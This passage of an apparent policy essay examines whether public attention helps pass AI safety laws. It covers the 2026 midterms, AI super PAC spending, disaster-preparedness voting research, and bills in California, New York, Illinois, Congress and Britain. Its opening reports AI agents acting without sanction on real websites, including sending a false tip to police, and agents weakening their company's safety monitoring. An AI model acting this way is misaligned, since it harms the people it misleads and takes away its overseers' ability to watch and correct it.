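In October the two companies disclosed many more incidents. On 9 October Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. One model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later OpenAI described two further cases, in which agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

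These disclosures would be a good test of the Lemoine effect. Researchers could count the stories about each incident and check whether later incidents got less coverage than earlier ones of similar severity. They would have to account for when companies release the news. Several incidents disclosed on the same day may produce a single round of stories, so a company that discloses them together may cause less alarm than an equally open company that discloses them a month apart.

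Coverage had not obviously stopped by November. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) said that global unease had grown after a string of hacking incidents. This is a newspaper's impression rather than a measurement, but one would expect the opposite if readers had already stopped caring.

The main official action in the United States that month came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In mid-October it confirmed that it had ordered both companies to hand over information, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It later also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry began in the summer, so the October disclosures can't have caused it, though they may have given investigators more to ask about.

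The FTC was using powers it already had, so it can keep requesting documents after the public loses interest. It can penalise a company that misled its customers about safety, but it can't require a licence for a dangerous model.

Anthropic acted faster than any government, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations when it disclosed its incidents. No law required this, and the company can restore access whenever it chooses.

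## How elections affect action on AI risk

Alarm after an AI incident may fade before a legislature can act, and elections leave even less time. Politicians who want to prevent a disaster usually have to face voters before anyone can tell whether the effort worked. But elections can also make politicians act quickly on a popular cause.

### Why prevention may earn few votes

Suppose a government makes AI companies pay for independent safety tests. The companies complain at once and some products arrive late, so voters notice the drawbacks before the next election. The benefit is a lower chance of a serious accident over the next ten or twenty years, when someone else may be in office. If the tests prevent an accident, voters can't tell that it would have happened without them. A minister who required no tests but responded well to an accident might get more credit than one who required them.

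Delay and invisibility are separate obstacles. If a town finishes a flood wall a year before an election, the benefit starts almost immediately, but voters can't see what the wall was worth unless a flood comes that year.

### Healy and Malhotra's study of disaster spending

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether American voters reward prevention. It combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties with records of disaster damage and federal spending in each county. The spending covered both relief after disasters, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences and contingency plans for earthquakes.

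Counties that get a lot of relief may differ from others in wealth, politics or weather, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time. They tested whether the president's party did better than usual in a county after the government had spent more there than usual, allowing for the national swing, the damage and the party's previous result.

The table uses their estimates to calculate how the party's vote share would change if spending rose from $1 to $10 per person. Preparedness spending averaged less than $2 per person before every election, so the preparedness rows are only for comparison.

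| Type of spending | Change in vote share (percentage points) | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| All relief | +0.77 | Yes |
| Relief paid directly to individuals | +0.89 | Yes |
| Relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris | −0.09 | No |
| All preparedness | −0.23 | No |
| Preparedness projects begun and finished within one presidential term | −0.24 | No |

By this estimate, the president's party gained one extra vote for about every $27,000 spent on relief, and none from spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra could rule out an effect of preparedness spending as large as that of relief, so imprecise data alone don't explain the difference.

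Preparedness was nevertheless very good value. Counties that received 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles (eight years) suffered about 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Total damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49 million. The extra spending cost $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented about $7 of damage in a single cycle. Flood defences last longer than one cycle, and Healy and Malhotra estimated a total return of about $15 per dollar, after allowing for wear and for later savings being worth less than immediate ones. The next dollar would probably save less than the average one, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first.

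Federal disaster spending shifted toward relief, which won votes, and away from preparedness, which saved money. Between the three years before the 1988 election and the three years before the 2004 election, relief spending rose from $5.00 to $68.18 per person, while preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53. The preparedness figures exclude grants to fire departments, most of which were related to terrorism.

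Healy and Malhotra's study gives less support to the argument from short horizons than its title suggests. If voters ignored preparedness because its benefits came too late, they should have given more credit for projects finished within one term, but they didn't. They also didn't respond more to spending in the year before an election than to earlier spending. Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic only in the sense that they won't reward spending on a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

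Voters may also prefer money paid to them personally. They gave no credit for clearing debris either, although it is a visible form of relief. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so we can't tell from the data whether voters would reward prevention spending paid to them directly. Like flood defences, AI safety rules protect everyone a little but pay no one.

### Evidence that voters can look further ahead

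Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller found that some German voters still rewarded the governing party for flood aid three years later. The Elbe flooded in August 2002, a few weeks before a national election, and the government responded with generous aid. Bechtel and Hainmueller estimated that this response added about 7 percentage points to the governing Social Democrats' vote in the flooded areas. About a quarter of the gain lasted until the 2005 election, and none remained by 2009.

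This doesn't contradict the American result, because Bechtel and Hainmueller measured how long people stay grateful for help they have received, whereas Healy and Malhotra also looked at help that comes before a disaster. Politicians can apparently expect voters to remember a visible benefit for several years, but a successful safety test gives voters no visible benefit to remember.

Voters sometimes support prevention. In November 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Most of the money was for the Central Valley, yet 67% of voters in Los Angeles County were in favour. Experts had called the valley's flood defences a "ticking time bomb" months before Katrina, but large-scale action came only afterwards. Californians were also voting on flood control by itself, so it did not compete with their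 other reasons for choosing a candidate.

Governments may be able to make prevention more visible without a disaster. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to work with local businesses on preparing for disasters. Healy and Malhotra compared the 2000 election with 1996 and found that the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere. However, officials chose the communities, which may have been moving towards the Democrats anyway.

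### Legislative calendars

Project Impact also shows that a change of government can end preventive work. The new Bush administration cancelled the program in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle whose damage the program was credited with limiting. The danger had not changed with the administration, and the same was true when President Trump's administration rescinded the AI directives in January 2025.

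Laws are harder to undo, but legislators have limited time to pass them. Each American Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not passed by the end lapses. Its sponsors can introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it has to go through committees and votes in both chambers again. In Britain, a private member's bill such as Alex Sobel's on superintelligence normally lapses at the end of the parliamentary session.

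An incident late in a Congress leaves legislators little time to pass a law. When Senator Hawley opened his investigation of the Hugging Face breach on 10 September 2026, the Congress had less than four months left. The House was away for about seven weeks of that time, mostly for the election campaign. A similar incident in early 2025 would have left legislators nearly two years, though alarm might have faded before they passed a law.

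An election can also remove an obstacle. The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so Ted Cruz, who blocked the AI safety board bill in September, will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee in January. He can still object when a senator asks for unanimous consent, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Negotiators who spent months working out what Cruz would accept will have to work with a new chair.

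### What candidates said about AI in the 2026 midterms

Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, candidates who talked about AI often talked about data centres. Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had held for many years. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that all three winners had taken a hard line against data centres.

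Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so the change did not obviously decide either race.

Democrats often connected data centres with the cost of living. A billboard for Jake Johnson, a congressional candidate in Minnesota, called for lower prices instead of data centres. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews ran advertisements that called the Republican senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline". Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the advertisements accused Graham of caring more about promoting the president's data centre than about lowering living costs. A voter who responded to either message may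 have been thinking mainly about bills.

Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said in a Newsweek discussion that voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than anger about any one thing AI had done. Young union members in Michigan told him they feared for careers they had just begun. Mamo admitted that policymakers did not yet have strong answers to such fears.

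### What the AI groups spent

Two rival networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, tried to influence AI policy. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that none of it was spent on elections, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million.

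Two networks of AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). They had spent $50.7 million by the end of the primaries. The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a safe seat in New York City, where Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, while groups that favoured AI safety spent nearly $19 million supporting him (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026).

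Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher, a poor return for the safety groups, which had spent more than twice as much as their opponents. The result was not much of a victory for light regulation either, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Lasher dismissed both sides.

After the primaries the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. OpenAI's president was funding one side, but Sam Altman, also of OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

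NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* described the advertisements both camps ran before the first primaries as about everything except AI. In one Texas primary, Leading the Future's Republican arm paid for almost half of all advertising in support of a candidate named Gober, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won, but if advertisements praise a candidate's views on other subjects, the result shows little about what voters think of the candidate's views on AI.

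Groups can also make their influence look greater by backing candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI groups copied, claimed success in about 92% of its races. But White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White concluded that the AI groups had followed the same pattern, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

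### Whether AI decided any contest

After the election, some commentators argued that AI had played a large part in the result. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres had helped the Democrats win. Aronoff (2026) pointed to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*. Newsweek, which had rated every member of Congress on AI policy, found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were AI "boosters".

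The Newsweek figure is weak evidence because it leaves out the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also 87%, being a booster made no difference. Republicans in Congress were on average much friendlier to data centres than Democrats, so in a bad year for Republicans, most defeated members would have been friendly to data centres whatever voters thought of them.

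It is also hard to tell whether AI decided the South Carolina race. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, the most they spent on any competitive general-election race, and Andrews won after making data centres a central part of the campaign. But Republicans did badly everywhere, which PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributes largely to voters' exhaustion with Trump. Suppose a Republican would win by 6 points in an ordinary year, but the national mood lowers that margin by 8 points and a data centre lowers it by 1. The Republican loses by 3 points, but would have lost by 2 without the data centre. To show that AI decided the race, researchers would have to separate the effect of the data centre from that of the national mood, for example by comparing towns near a planned data centre with similar towns elsewhere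 in the state.

Polls of voters also leave it unclear how much AI affected their votes. Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal polls for Republicans, said that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which more than half of voters called data centres a major factor. As in the polls before the election, the gap probably comes from how the pollsters asked their questions. In the exit polls, most people who opposed a local data centre voted Democratic, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted Republican.

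Nobody has therefore shown that the issue of AI decided any race for Congress or governor. Voters gave their clearest verdicts on 41 local ballot measures about data centres and related developments. They approved 27 that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. The only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large developments. The communities were not a random sample, since measures are most likely where a project has already caused a dispute. But the measures let people vote directly against a data centre even if they would never choose a senator based on that issue, much as Californians had voted directly on flood control.

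### When elections make politicians act

A popular cause can affect policy without deciding an election. If both leading candidates support it, as Bores and Lasher did with AI safety, whoever wins has promised to act. Abbott and Shapiro acted before anyone had voted, presumably because they expected opposition to data centres to matter. A study of election results alone would miss this effect.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by survey researchers, expects the backlash to continue. In their August survey, even 52% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. The article argues that Democrats now have an electoral incentive to include AI regulation in their plans for the new Congress. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents also put AI companies alongside health insurers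 and drug companies.

Electoral pressure may lead politicians to act on the wrong problems, since most complaints about data centres have little to do with AI risk. A new member of Congress could show voters limits on water use and noise before 2028, whereas a licensing system for the most capable models would take longer and be less visible to voters.

Attack advertising might discourage politicians from proposing strict rules even if it rarely changes votes, because few want to risk having several million dollars of it aimed at them. The 2026 results probably weakened that threat. Fortune (2026) reported that La Shawn Ford, who had supported state laws on AI and cryptocurrency, won a congressional primary in Illinois although Fairshake spent nearly $2.5 million opposing him. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Bores's defeat was unlikely to scare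 other candidates away from AI safety. The attacks made Bores, at least, much better known.

### If the danger is only a few years away

The argument from short horizons depends on the harm coming after today's politicians have left office, but some forecasts now put it sooner. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, had told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", which is half of a senator's term.

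Members of the House elected in November 2026 face voters again two years later. Suppose they believe a catastrophe will come unless they act, and that it is equally likely to come at any time in the next 30 years. The chance that it would come before their next election is 2 in 30, or about 7%. If they instead believe it will come within three years, the chance is 2 in 3, so ignoring the danger until after the election is much riskier.

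A forecast that AI will soon become dangerous can change politicians' incentives only if they believe it, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has called fears of extinction overstated. Even if politicians acted on the forecast, voters might not be able to tell whether they had prevented a disaster. If Congress passed strict rules in 2027 and nothing had happened by 2030, some voters would credit the rules and others would say there had never been any danger. In Healy and Malhotra's study, voters did not reward politicians even for preparedness projects finished within one term, so politicians might not win many votes for preventing an AI disaster even if it were expected soon.

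Legislative delays also matter more when the forecast is short. The three years in Christiano's forecast include one full Congress, from January 2027 to January 2029, and less than a year of the next. If an AI bill lapsed when the first Congress ended, its sponsors would have about ten months to reintroduce it, pass it and put it into effect.

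## Whether AI laws need public attention to pass

Campaigners who think a law must pass within a few years often try to hurry legislators by making AI a bigger public issue. The attention view implies this should help, since leaders give more time to problems that are high on the agenda. But some people who work on AI policy think publicity can lead to a worse law than quiet negotiation would, or to no law at all.

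### The case for settling safety rules quietly

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Seductive Salience* that once an AI issue becomes prominent, the outcome depends more on the wider political mood than on the merits of any proposal. He expects voters who have heard about AI job losses to blame AI for unemployment whatever its cause, and politicians to link AI to whatever they already campaign on. Bernie Sanders, who has long fought large corporations, came to support a pause in AI development, and Josh Hawley, a critic of the big technology companies, came to oppose the AI developers. Support for action then rises and falls with the economy and rival news stories, which people working on AI policy can neither predict nor control.

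Leicht accepts this volatility where a rough answer is good enough or where nothing could pass without public pressure, as with large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs to AI. Leicht thinks safety rules for the most capable models need more precision, because a slightly wrong version can do the opposite of what its supporters want. A heavy-handed rule might lead companies to use their strongest systems only internally, where the public would have less say over them. It might also depend on a technical detail that soon stops mattering. Leicht thinks treaties need the same precision, and expects progress on them to come from meetings of officials rather than from a popular movement.

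Leicht therefore advises people on both sides to settle the rules that need precision before the public takes an interest. They could even use their political money to persuade politicians to talk about something else. They should also have proposals ready for issues that will become prominent anyway. Someone worried about job losses might explain to politicians now why a general rise in corporate tax would work better than a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process. Kingdon similarly argued that a policy window is useful only to people who already have a workable proposal.

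Leicht's main example of what goes wrong is a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both of whom AI safety campaigners had introduced to the subject. Leicht considers the bill incoherent, with almost no chance of passing, and says even sympathisers defended it only as a way to send a message. That judgement depends partly on Leicht's view that a pause is a bad idea. Leicht concedes that people who think catastrophe is very likely may reasonably prefer volatile politics, since they have little to lose.

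One objection is that it is undemocratic to keep voters out of a decision that could affect all of them. Leicht replies that elected representatives may try to work out a solution during their terms, and that voters can then judge the result. But a private negotiation leaves little record of who asked for which change, so voters can't fully judge what their representatives did.

### Who benefits when few people are watching

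The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how European countries and Japan decide the rules for corporate takeovers, a subject that matters greatly to managers but interests few voters. Culpepper (2010), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Culpepper calls bargaining over subjects that voters neglect "quiet politics". *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) traces managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and to legislators' deference, and gives much less weight to campaign donations.

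Governments defer to business partly by giving technical questions to expert committees. Many committee members work for the companies concerned or owe their appointment to them, so their answers tend to suit business. Groups with less money can win if they get journalists to cover a question and voters to care about it, but they can do this for only a few issues at a time.

A later article, Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), adds some exceptions. It discusses Danish trade unions that are strong enough to benefit from private bargaining themselves. Business can also win in public when it is united. Swiss business associations helped turn voters against an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms. When companies are divided, governments can play them off against one another, as the British government did with the large banks after the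 financial crisis.

Leicht and Culpepper agree that organised insiders write the rules when the public isn't paying attention. Leicht is more hopeful because AI safety groups now have money, policy ideas and contacts in Washington, which makes them more like the Danish unions than like ordinary voters in a dispute over takeovers. The record of actual bills can help show whether these groups are strong enough to bargain with the AI companies on equal terms.

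### The reply that companies concede little without pressure

Many advocates of regulation think quiet bargaining would favour the companies. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that one side has turned up organised at every stage of AI legislation, "and it hasn't been the public, yet". *The current bottleneck is political will*, another essay on the forum, argues that the basic safety practices have been known from the start, but companies don't adopt them while they are competing, so governments would have to enforce them.

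The second essay cites a tentative estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt of how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Greenblatt puts the risk at about 45% if the world tries roughly as hard as it does today, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. These are one person's judgements, but anyone who shares them will think a reduction that large is worth some badly drafted bills.

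Some advocates would draw public attention to AI by talking about other harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that AI's risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. It proposes using these everyday worries to create demand for policies that would also reduce larger risks. But Leicht's argument suggests that voters roused by a message about children may get a law about children, and legislators may then feel they have dealt with AI.

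Leicht calls it rational for advocates to seek publicity if companies refuse every compromise, but directs this argument mostly at the companies. If they hold out, they gain a few months without regulation but risk much harsher rules once populist politicians take up the subject. The prospect of public anger should therefore push both sides to settle early. This argument depends on the companies' foresight, and Leading the Future's spending against Alex Bores suggests that some of the industry preferred to fight.

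Both camps rely on companies fearing the public, so they disagree less than they seem to. Leicht wants the public to remain a background threat, while advocates doubt that companies will keep fearing a public that never shows that it cares.

### California's famous defeat and its successor

California's SB 1047 was the first AI safety bill to attract wide attention in the United States. It would have required developers of the largest models to plan against catastrophes and to be able to shut down the models they controlled. The state attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

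State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the state senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, according to a legislative history by Maria Bustamante. In August, after advice from the industry, Wiener removed a planned new regulatory division and a penalty for perjury. The lower house then passed the bill 48 to 16, and the senate approved the amended version 30 to 9. Opposition in the senate had grown even though the bill was weaker, perhaps because companies had by then explained their objections to more legislators.

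Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes staunch resistance from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom afterwards. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's co-sponsors, complained that the veto ignored overwhelming public support (*Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support*, 2024).

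The companies won, although on a simple reading of Culpepper they should have lost such a public fight. But the people following it were mostly journalists, technologists and politicians. Californians who told a pollster that they supported the bill were expressing concern, but Newsom had little reason to think that many of them would base their votes on it.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. He argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In the previous 30 days, he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks, none of them as well known as SB 1047.

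Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls it a pared-back successor that builds on a June 2025 report by a state working group. SB 53 left out the requirement to be able to shut models down. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, describes it as largely a transparency law.

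SB 1047 and SB 53 make a useful comparison because they had the same sponsor and governor. Leicht could point out that an expert report and a more modest text succeeded where a famous confrontation had failed. But SB 53 was hardly quiet either, as Lima-Strong (2025) describes a tumultuous year of negotiations and intense debate in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*. SB 53 may also owe its existence to the defeat of SB 1047, which Newsom said had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. Having publicly promised to work on the problem, he would have found it awkward to do nothing the following year.

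### A loud bill and a private rewrite in New York

The RAISE Act was perhaps the most high-profile AI proposal in New York, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators passed it in public on 12 June 2025, but its final wording came out of private talks with Governor Kathy Hochul at the end of the year.

Governor Hochul first offered the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act the text of California's SB 53. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists what the sponsors won back. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and must report one if they reasonably believe it has occurred. A new state office will oversee AI. The sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and a threshold based on computing costs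 that would have covered companies with little revenue, including Chinese ones. eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that Hochul proposed cutting penalties from $10–30 million to $1 million. The March 2026 amendments did reduce them, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

The private talks removed most of what companies disliked, as Culpepper would expect. But Hochul gave a reason that Leicht might also have given. Her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), said that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The need for precision doesn't explain the whole rewrite, since the negotiators could have made the ban on releasing dangerous models more specific instead of removing it.

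Both sides welcomed the outcome. Tech:NYC (2025), the industry group, called the alignment with California a positive step, while the bill's sponsors celebrated a win over millions of dollars of lobbying (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). National politics may have made it harder for Hochul to veto the bill altogether. She signed it eight days after President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026), and a veto would have looked like giving way.

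### Illinois and the near-unanimous audit law

Illinois offers the best evidence for Leicht's view. Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* that legislators there held two long hearings in April 2026 on nearly four dozen AI bills, then negotiated privately with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had hired lobbyists in the state capital. The legislators announced SB 315 on 13 May. The senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the house unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

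SB 315 passed quickly even though it goes further than the state laws it resembles. It follows California and New York in most respects but adds the country's first annual independent audits, according to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. TechNet, a group of technology executives, said auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without any national standard. A coalition of start-ups called the audits expensive.

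Business was therefore divided, and the two large developers got a law they supported. Both developers wanted states to adopt matching rules while there was no federal rule. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that amendments requested by Anthropic, Senate Republicans, a state agency and the campaign group Secure AI clarified who could carry out audits, postponed a deadline from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the law created no civil liability.

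The negotiators also set aside a stricter house bill that would have required child protection plans for chatbots. Anthropic had supported that bill too. The bill's senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" that came up in the talks. In private, the negotiators kept the rules on catastrophic risk and dropped the ones on children, even though jobs and children may be the best subjects for mobilising the public. Some of the other seven bills in the package may have made up for this.

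Earlier publicity helped even in Illinois. Legislators there could move quickly because California and New York had already fought over the text and companies had decided what they could accept. Without those fights, OpenAI and Anthropic might have had less reason to want a third matching law.

### The moratorium that 99 senators rejected

In 2025 Republicans tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's budget bill. The House approved it. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) calls the measure the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta.

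Under Ted Cruz's Senate version, states that kept enforcing AI laws risked losing federal broadband money. Opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* describes how, in the last two weeks of June, the Democrat Maria Cantwell held a roundtable with attorneys general, published letters from hundreds of organisations and officials, and spoke on the Senate floor.

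Cruz agreed a weaker version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, but she abandoned the deal. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) adds that senators were hurrying to finish the budget before the 4 July holiday, which made a disputed clause easier to drop. On 1 July they voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since nearly everyone who had favoured the clause must have voted to remove it, presumably because it was going to lose.

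The opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws had little in common. Republicans cited deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Edward Markey, a Democrat, said Congress would not "sell out our kids" to enrich technology billionaires, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Leicht treats the fights over such moratoriums as proof that a coalition like this can stop a measure, because its members only have to agree that they dislike it.

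Suppose 40 senators care about children, 35 about states' rights and 24 about jobs. All 99 can vote to delete a clause that threatens all three. But if each group wants a different federal law to replace it, no proposal has a majority.

### Congress in 2026

The AI bills of 2026 tested whether Congress could agree on a law. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page text would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan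 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits. The day before Saxena's report, the House did pass a bill about data centres' effect on energy costs. It would make state regulators consider a standard under which data centres pay the full cost of the new power they need. Leicht's argument predicts this kind of result, since data centres were already a prominent issue with voters.

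Alarm about AI in the Senate reached its highest point of the year in September, when senators also drafted the year's most ambitious AI bill. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill within a week. By the next day they were disagreeing over how far it should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). The negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month, Everett and Gold thought it unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

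Publicity got senators to negotiate but did not resolve their disagreements over state laws and federal power, which predated the public alarm. The publicity may have made agreement harder, since alarmed constituents can see a compromise as surrender even if it seems reasonable in private, but there is no evidence that this happened.

After the election, Democrats preparing to take over Congress began to compete over who would act on AI. On 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader. The letter said the Senate was acting too slowly and asked for a "day-one plan" that covered outside evaluation of models, cyberattacks and biological threats. It also suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control. *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that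 Senate Democrats were debating how to legislate quickly. The letter openly presented AI safety as a chance to win voters' trust before the next presidential election. Leicht had hoped that negotiators would have this period to themselves, with little public attention.

### Britain's postponed bill

Britain had less of a public fight over AI legislation, but it has not passed a law either. The Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but the government has not introduced the bill. A parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come first.

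ControlAI has kept MPs' attention on the subject, but its supporters in Parliament have not forced the government to either pass a bill or openly reject one. No vote has failed, and no minister has vetoed anything. Low public attention can leave room for compromise, as it did in Illinois, but it also lets a government delay keeping a promise with little political damage.

### What attention predicts

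Nobody has counted news stories about all these bills using the same method, so the levels of attention below are rough judgements based on how journalists and lawyers described the bills. "Attention" here means coverage and political interest, not how much voters cared.

| Bill | Attention | Who drove it | What negotiators weakened or removed | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | High | Wiener, campaigners and the companies opposing it | A new regulatory division and a perjury penalty | Newsom vetoed it |
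| California SB 53 (2025) | Fairly high | Wiener, after the earlier veto | SB 1047's shutdown requirement | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | High, with private final talks | Its sponsors and technology lobbyists | The ban on releasing unsafe models, and the penalties | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Low outside the state capitol | Legislators, Secure AI, OpenAI and Anthropic | A deadline, while a separate child protection bill stalled | Mostly starts in January 2027 |
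| Moratorium on state laws (2025) | High | State officials and senators from both parties | Its length, in a compromise that collapsed | The Senate removed it |
| Federal safety bills (2026) | Very high in September | AI incidents, a resignation and rival senators | No final text | None became law |
| British AI bill | Modest | ControlAI and some MPs | No published text | Not introduced |

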